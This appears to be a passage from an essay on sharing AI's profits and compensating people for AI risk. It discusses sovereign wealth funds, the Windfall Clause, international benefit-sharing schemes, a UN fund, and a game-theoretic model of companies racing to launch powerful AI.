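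Hartwick's rule does not fit AI profits well. Selling a barrel of oil leaves one fewer for the next generation, but people can use an AI model without using it up. If AI stays profitable, later people can take their share from later profits. The rule is more relevant if competition soon drives profits down, leaving only the first generation with a windfall to invest. The rule does not help with extinction, because capital cannot replace the people who would have used it.

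Norway follows a cautious version of the idea. The government puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad and is now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. Since 2001 a guideline has limited spending, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government first estimated at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. The money goes into the national budget, where it funds services such as schools and hospitals rather than direct payments to citizens.

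Alaska's constitution requires the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties and certain other mineral income in a permanent fund. The state keeps the principal for later residents, but since 1982 it has used part of the fund's income to pay current residents a yearly dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Residents can see what they receive, and politicians find it hard to take away. However, money spent on dividends is not available for schools.

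Alaska originally planned to pay each adult $50 for every year they had lived there since statehood in 1959. The US Supreme Court struck down the plan in 1982 because it treated newer residents unequally. Counting years would be better justified for an AI fund, because people who have lived with the danger longer have borne more of it.

Suppose an AI fund starts with $1,000 per person and earns 4% a year after inflation. The table shows what happens over 50 years if the fund pays out all, half or none of that return and the population stays the same. The last column shows what it could pay each year from then on if it paid out its whole return.

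| Share of return paid out | Payment in first year | Total paid over 50 years | Fund after 50 years | Possible yearly payment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $40 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $40 |
| Half | $20 | $1,692 | $2,692 | $108 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $7,107 | $284 |

If the fund paid out half its return each year, the yearly payment would take 35 years to reach the $40 that paying out the full return would give from the start. A woman with 15 years left to live would receive $600 in total if the fund paid out all its return, $346 if it paid out half, and nothing if it saved everything.

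If the $1,000 is her compensation, even the $600 is too little, because the fund would be keeping her principal for people who may never face the danger. A payment for risk belongs to the person who bears the risk, unlike Norway's oil, which arguably belongs to every generation of Norwegians. Norway's rule therefore makes sense for oil, but this fund should pay out when the danger occurs. If the danger is the same every year and lasts indefinitely, $40 a year is about right. If nearly all of it falls in the next ten years, the fund should spend everything in that time, paying each person about $123 a year.

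Nobody knows how long the danger will last, so a fund could begin with the higher payments and keep a small reserve in case the danger continued. Saving everything for 50 years would be hard to defend however long the danger lasts, because many of the people who had borne the risk would die before the first payment.

### Saving for a richer future, or making it safer

Saving also does less good if later people are rich. With logarithmic welfare, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. Suppose incomes grow by 1.75% a year, so that people are 2.4 times as rich after 50 years. A dollar in the fund, growing at 4% a year, will be $7.11 by then and do about three times as much good as a dollar spent now. If AI raises income growth to 10% a year, people will be 117 times as rich, and the saved dollar will do about a sixteenth as much good as a dollar spent now. A fund that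 owned AI shares would probably earn more than 4% in such a boom, but it would have to grow as fast as incomes for a saved dollar to do as much good as one spent now.

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit warns against treating harm as less important merely because it happens later. A better reason to give later people less money is that they may be richer, but not all of them will be. AI could make the average person 100 times as rich and leave Malawian farmers no better off. It would make more sense to reserve money for whoever is poor in 2076 than for everyone alive then.

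Parfit also considers the argument that later victims are cheaper to compensate. At a 4% annual return, a developer that expects to owe someone $10,000 in 50 years needs to set aside only $1,407 today. But this is a reason to worry less about later harm only if the victim gets the money. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a developer that sets nothing aside, or whose successors could not find the victims.

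Amina would benefit most from a reserve, but a catastrophe that ruined her country might also make the fund's shares worthless. Vaccine factories, stores of food and spare parts for power grids would be more useful to her than a stake in Anthropic. The Norwegian government keeps a reserve of this kind on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen, where a vault holds duplicate seeds from around the world in case other collections are lost. Such supplies would not make up for everything, but they could help keep people above a decent minimum.

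Preventing the catastrophe would be better still, even though it wouldn't improve Amina's life. Someone else would probably be born in her place, with more money and better health. On Parfit's impersonal view, that is as good a reason to prevent it as helping Amina herself would be. Safety work can also protect people alive now, and it is the only kind of spending that makes it more likely that there will be future people at all. For the sake of people not yet born, there is therefore a stronger case for spending the money on safety work than on a savings fund, provided the work actually lowers the risk.

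If developers remove the danger by 2035, they will owe nothing to a child born in 2040, because they will never have exposed her to it. Her parents will still have a claim for the years they lived with it.

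## Proposals for sharing AI's gains across borders

A few proposals, unlike most of the pledges, would send AI's gains to people in every country. The most detailed dates from 2020, when record AI profits seemed so remote that promising to share them would have cost a company very little.

### A promise to share enormous profits

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach levels no company has seen before. Signing would be voluntary, but the promise would then be binding. The amount depends on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of world output. The suggested brackets work like those of an income tax:

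| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket given away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

At today's world output of $117 trillion, payments start at a profit of $117 billion, and the rate rises from 1% to 20% at $1.17 trillion. A company with a $2 trillion annual profit would owe $10.5 billion on the $1,053 billion in the second bracket and $166 billion on the $830 billion in the third. The total of $176.5 billion is nearly 9% of its profit, or about $21.50 for each person alive.

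In 2020 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything, but some technology companies have since reached that level. A company that made $150 billion in profit, roughly what Alphabet earned before tax in 2025, would owe $330 million, or four cents for each person in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small early payments like this so that recipients could get organised while little money was at stake. A company that had paid for several years would also find it harder to claim that it never meant to be bound.

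The report is mostly about lost jobs and inequality, but it also mentions repayment for risk. O'Keefe and colleagues hope the clause will compensate people who bear the harmful side effects of AI. They also think it would be wrong for a few owners to keep the profits when humanity had borne the risk.

However, the sums don't depend on the size of that risk, so a careful company and a reckless one with the same profit would owe the same amount. Competition could also shrink the payments. If ten companies earned $200 billion each, instead of one earning $2 trillion, each would owe $830 million. The payment per person would fall from $21.50 to about $1, even though ten companies racing one another might well be more dangerous than one.

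The money would come only after AI had succeeded, as would the share that Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Even a company paying $176.5 billion every year would need 74 years to cover the $13 trillion debt for a 1-in-1,000 risk of death.

### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues treat a worldwide scheme as the sensible default. They leave open whether each country should get the same amount, whether shares should be proportional to population, and whether poorer countries should get more or be paid sooner.

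One sketched proposal, the Windfall Trust, would make every living person an equal beneficiary. This fits the principle of equal payment for equal danger better than any pledge a company has made. The trustees could invest some of the money for later beneficiaries, and people could hold the trustees to account in court. The proposal allows for a version limited to adults, which would exclude children, who have the most years of life to lose.

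In another sketch, the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts would choose the projects that do the most good per dollar. Most of those are in the poorest countries, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest guaranteeing every country a set amount, possibly in proportion to its population. A third body would pay teams to use AI for the UN's development goals, such as ending hunger.

O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that all the money should be given out as cash to everyone. They cite GiveWell, a charity evaluator, which found that preventing malaria does more good per dollar than giving people money. If the money is a debt, the people who are owed it should decide how to use it, and O'Keefe and colleagues do suggest letting the public elect some of the people who spend it.

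Paying everyone directly would be very difficult because roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity and about 1.3 billion adults have no bank or mobile-money account. A fund would have to identify people reliably to prevent some from collecting twice. India did something similar when it gave more than a billion residents a number tied to their fingerprints and irises, at a cost of a little over a dollar each. World, a private project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, has had more trouble. It scans people's irises to prove that each is a different person. Kenya suspended it in 2023 over privacy concerns, and a Kenyan court later ordered it to delete the data it had collected there.

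If finding and paying one person cost $2, administration would use up about 9% of a $21.50 payment, and a $1 payment would not be worth sending. The trust could let small sums build up for several years, though some people would die before they were paid.

A fund this large would also be a target for governments and thieves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest recruiting managers from many countries, barring them from approving grants that mainly benefit their own countries, and giving an outside body the right to sue the managers. Even if these measures kept the managers honest, they would not give the recipients any control over the fund.

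Their report describes a Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo for the first atomic bombs. The company made so much money that in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. The Congolese had no say in the offer or the refusal.

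### Would a company sign, and would it pay?

The directors of an American company are supposed to act in its shareholders' interests, and a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars may seem to breach that duty. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company made it. They compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually brought him more than $5 billion. Investors had valued the company at only $100 million earlier that year, so the grant was probably reasonable at the time. In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that shareholders had challenged corporate gifts in seven American cases and lost every time.

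A promise to share AI's gains would have had a small expected cost for a company in 2019. If the company had a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards, the promise would have cost about $650 million, discounted at 10% a year. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave away $447 million in cash.

The argument is much weaker today. If a company now saw a 10% chance of owing the same amount each year from 2035, the promise would cost it about $190 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues expected this problem and urged companies to sign early. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, have more freedom to make such a promise, but they must still persuade investors to accept it.

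A company might sign to please its customers, attract staff or discourage governments from taking more. O'Keefe said in his talk that he had mentioned the idea informally at a few places and that reactions were generally positive. OpenAI's old limits on investors' profits were the nearest equivalent. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) pointed out that no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that forced it to share profits above a set level. OpenAI removed its limits later that year.

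*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), by Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack, models whether companies would join such an agreement. The companies compete to build a transformative system and feel pressure to release it before it is safe. A company that has promised to give away part of its winnings has less reason to neglect safety in order to win, and it benefits if its rivals have made the same promise. In the model, companies gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to leave even after learning how capable their rivals are. The result depends on companies believing one another's promises, which OpenAI's change of structure has probably made harder.

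Some ways of escaping the promise are easy to block. The contract could count subsidiaries' profits. If a company sold its AI to a rival that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit.

Defiance of the contract is a bigger problem, because a company that earns $2 trillion a year would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company should pay the recipients' legal fees and give them access to any AI that would help the company in court. O'Keefe also asked who inside such a company could give orders to its AI, and whether the AI would obey the law if its operators told it not to. Nobody has a good answer to these questions yet, and they can't be settled in a contract.

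### Sharing money, models or computing power

A paper by Dennis and colleagues, most of whose lead authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), considers a wider range of schemes. Companies and governments could share the proceeds of AI, access to AI systems, or the resources needed to build them, such as computing power and data.

They find three main motives for sharing. Supporters may want poorer countries to grow faster or to be able to develop and regulate technology for themselves. Leading AI countries may also want allies and customers. Compensation for bearing AI's risks is not among the main motives they identify.

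*Sharing the AI Windfall* treats risk as a subject for bargaining. It suggests that the US government could offer other countries AI's benefits in return for following safety rules, much as it offered peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s under its "Atoms for Peace" programme. The aim would be to build a coalition for safe AI, or to protect the US lead and so leave more time for safety work.

A bargain like this could make everyone safer, but the payments would go to countries with something to offer in return. A government with $10 billion to spend on safety agreements would do best to approach countries that have large data centres or make parts for AI chips. It would have little reason to pay Malawi, which could not build a dangerous system. Malawians would be safer but would receive no compensation for the risk that remained.

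Money has the advantage that people can spend it on whatever they need. Governments could tax AI profits and send some of the revenue abroad as aid, though only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that a group of governments could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. If the companies paid dividends, the payments would grow if the companies did.

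Cheaper access to AI would help people who can use it. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in the poorest countries. A company could charge less there, as Netflix does, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Subsidies may be unnecessary if prices keep falling and free models remain nearly as good as the best ones.

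Free AI models don't help people who are offline, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. One study found that in sub-Saharan Africa, 47% of people in cities used the internet, compared with 12% in the countryside. Other people lack access for political reasons. In early 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their chatbots in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria or Belarus. About a fifth of humanity lives in those six countries and shares the risk of extinction from AI.

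Computing power mainly helps people who build AI. Countries could pool it, as European governments pooled resources for particle physics at CERN, or pay for developers in poor countries to rent chips over the internet. But chips are of little use without engineers, and only about one in five of the AI researchers who trained in India in 2022 reportedly stayed there.

Sharing models or computing power can also increase the danger that people ought to be compensated for. Suppose a free medical model saves 100,000 lives a year, but also creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses it to start a pandemic that kills a billion people. The expected deaths would equal the lives saved. A company cannot take back a model once it has published it for anyone to download. A narrow system that reads X-rays is safer to share than one that can advise on any kind of biology.

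Dennis and colleagues therefore discuss keeping powerful models on the developer's servers, where the company can limit how people use them. But the company or its government can also cut off access for other reasons. If Malawi's hospitals came to rely on an American model, Washington could threaten to withdraw it during a trade dispute. A powerful government could also restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then demand concessions for lifting the restriction. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* argues that, with the United States and China so far ahead, benefit sharing is likely to concentrate power further.

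Money is better than access to AI for repaying people, because nobody in Washington can take back money that a family has already received. A donor can still stop future payments, and the money can still buy something dangerous. Access to AI is better suited to a development programme that does not claim to settle a debt.

Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, in December 2025. The framework combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer and training, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It starts from the concern that billions of people, especially outside the rich world, could miss out on AI's benefits. Stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities would help everyone at risk, including people who never use AI, by preventing harm rather than by paying them.

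### The United Nations fund

In September 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to help countries that lack the computing power, data and skills to benefit from AI. Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact the same month and asked the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, to propose voluntary ways to pay for this help. In February 2026 he called for a fund of $3 billion. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to raise any money still needed.

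The fund could do a lot to help a university in Nairobi train engineers. It would support countries according to what they lack, so a German pensioner would get nothing. It is not meant as compensation, and would be tiny if it were, at about 37 cents for each person alive. Contributions would not depend on how much danger each country's companies create, whereas the international nuclear fund charges its members mostly by reactor capacity.

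The UN has one advantage over the other places where governments discuss AI: nearly every country is a member. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count showing that 118 countries had no part in any of seven major AI agreements made elsewhere. Malawi's government would have some say over a UN fund, though that might not reassure Malawians who distrust their government.

The table compares the main schemes. None of them combines a binding promise with payments to people while they are still bearing the risk.

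| Scheme | Does it reach every country? | Exposure or need? | Anything for later generations? | When does it pay? | Is it binding? | Do recipients have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, paid to a Windfall Trust | Yes | Equal shares, which fit exposure | Trustees could invest for them | After record profits | Yes, once a company signs | They could hold trustees to account in court |
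| Windfall Clause, paid to an expert-run fund | Possibly, with a minimum for each country | Mostly need | Optional | After record profits | Yes, once a company signs | Little, unless the public elects managers |
| Cheaper access to AI models | No, some countries are shut out | Neither, since it favours people who are online | No | Before any catastrophe | Usually not | Little |
| Shared computing power | Mainly countries with skilled developers | Partly need | Skills and equipment may last | Before any catastrophe | Depends on the agreement | Depends on who runs the pool |
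| International fund holding AI shares | Depends on the design | Undecided | Yes, if it keeps the shares | When companies pay dividends | Only if governments sign a treaty | Undecided |
| UN fund for AI | Developing countries | Need | Skills and equipment may last | Before any catastrophe | No, contributions are voluntary | Through their governments |

### Would sharing the prize slow the race?

If companies had less to gain from winning, they might also take fewer risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* tests this idea with a model of two rivals, each deciding whether to launch a powerful AI system before the other.

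Let *V* be the value of the system if it is safe, *π* the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of launching it, and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each rival. The loser receives a share *S* of the prize. The winner can expect

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the loser can expect

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe costs both of them the same, so it cancels out when a rival compares winning with losing. Each prefers to launch first as soon as

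*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Suppose launching costs $0.9 trillion, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe would cost each rival $100 trillion, and the loser gets nothing. Each rival assumes that the other will launch if it doesn't, so it wants to launch first if the system is worth more than $1 trillion. But the winner's expected loss from a catastrophe is $10 trillion, so launching is profitable only if the system is worth more than about $12.1 trillion. Between these two values, a rival launches even though it expects to lose money. The paper calls this range the "suicide region".

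A worse catastrophe only widens the range. If it would cost each rival $200 trillion, the top rises to about $23.2 trillion, while the bottom stays at $1 trillion.

Sharing the prize with the loser can close the range. The share required is

*S* = (1 − *π*)*D* / [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*],

which is about 48% in the original example. Neither rival would then want to launch first until the system was worth about $23.2 trillion, the point at which a launch benefits the two of them together.

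The paper cites the Windfall Clause as a way to share the prize, but the clause sends money to the public, while the model depends on paying the rival. If the winner gave a fifth of the prize to the public and the loser still got nothing, the prize value at which each competitor would want to launch first would rise only from $1 trillion to $1.25 trillion. The winner would have to give the public about 96% of the prize to make both competitors as cautious as an almost even split between them would.

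It is hard for one payment both to slow the race and to compensate people for the risk. The payment that does most to slow the race goes to a rival company that is also endangering everybody, and others who bear the risk, such as a girl in Azerbaijan, get none of it. An agreement could serve both purposes if the two rivals gave the public 40% of the profits and kept 30% each, whoever won. Neither would then gain by launching first. However, competition law would probably forbid two companies from splitting their profits like this without a government's permission.

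Sharing money would do less to stop a company that thinks it is safer than its rival. Suppose it gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 85%. If an unsafe system would cause a $100 trillion loss, then by its own estimate the company reduces the expected loss by $5 trillion by launching first. It would rather launch first even if the system were worth nothing, and splitting the prize equally would not change that. Anthropic's argument that its presence makes the race safer carries this risk, since two companies could each sincerely believe it about themselves.

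The paper also considers requiring a company to deposit money before it launches a system and forfeit it if the company launches without an independent safety certificate. To make the company as cautious as society would want, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to each rival, or $200 trillion in the example. No company could pay that, but a smaller deposit would still encourage some caution. A government could distribute a forfeited deposit to the people at risk, paying them for their exposure before any harm occurred.

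The model's gloomiest result depends on assuming that if one rival holds back, the other will launch at the same level of risk. If waiting gave both of them time to make the system safer, the risk of catastrophe would no longer cancel out when each compared launching with waiting. The paper cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, a research organisation, which found that two countries can settle on mutual restraint before a race begins if the expected harm from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Inspections could help too, because a country that can see its rival is years behind has time to wait. But if it saw that the rival was about to win, it might rush out an unsafe system.

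The effect of sharing also depends on what the winner shares. Dennis and colleagues warn that giving technology to a lagging country could bring it close enough to the lead to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Cash is less likely to do this, unless the country spends it on chips.
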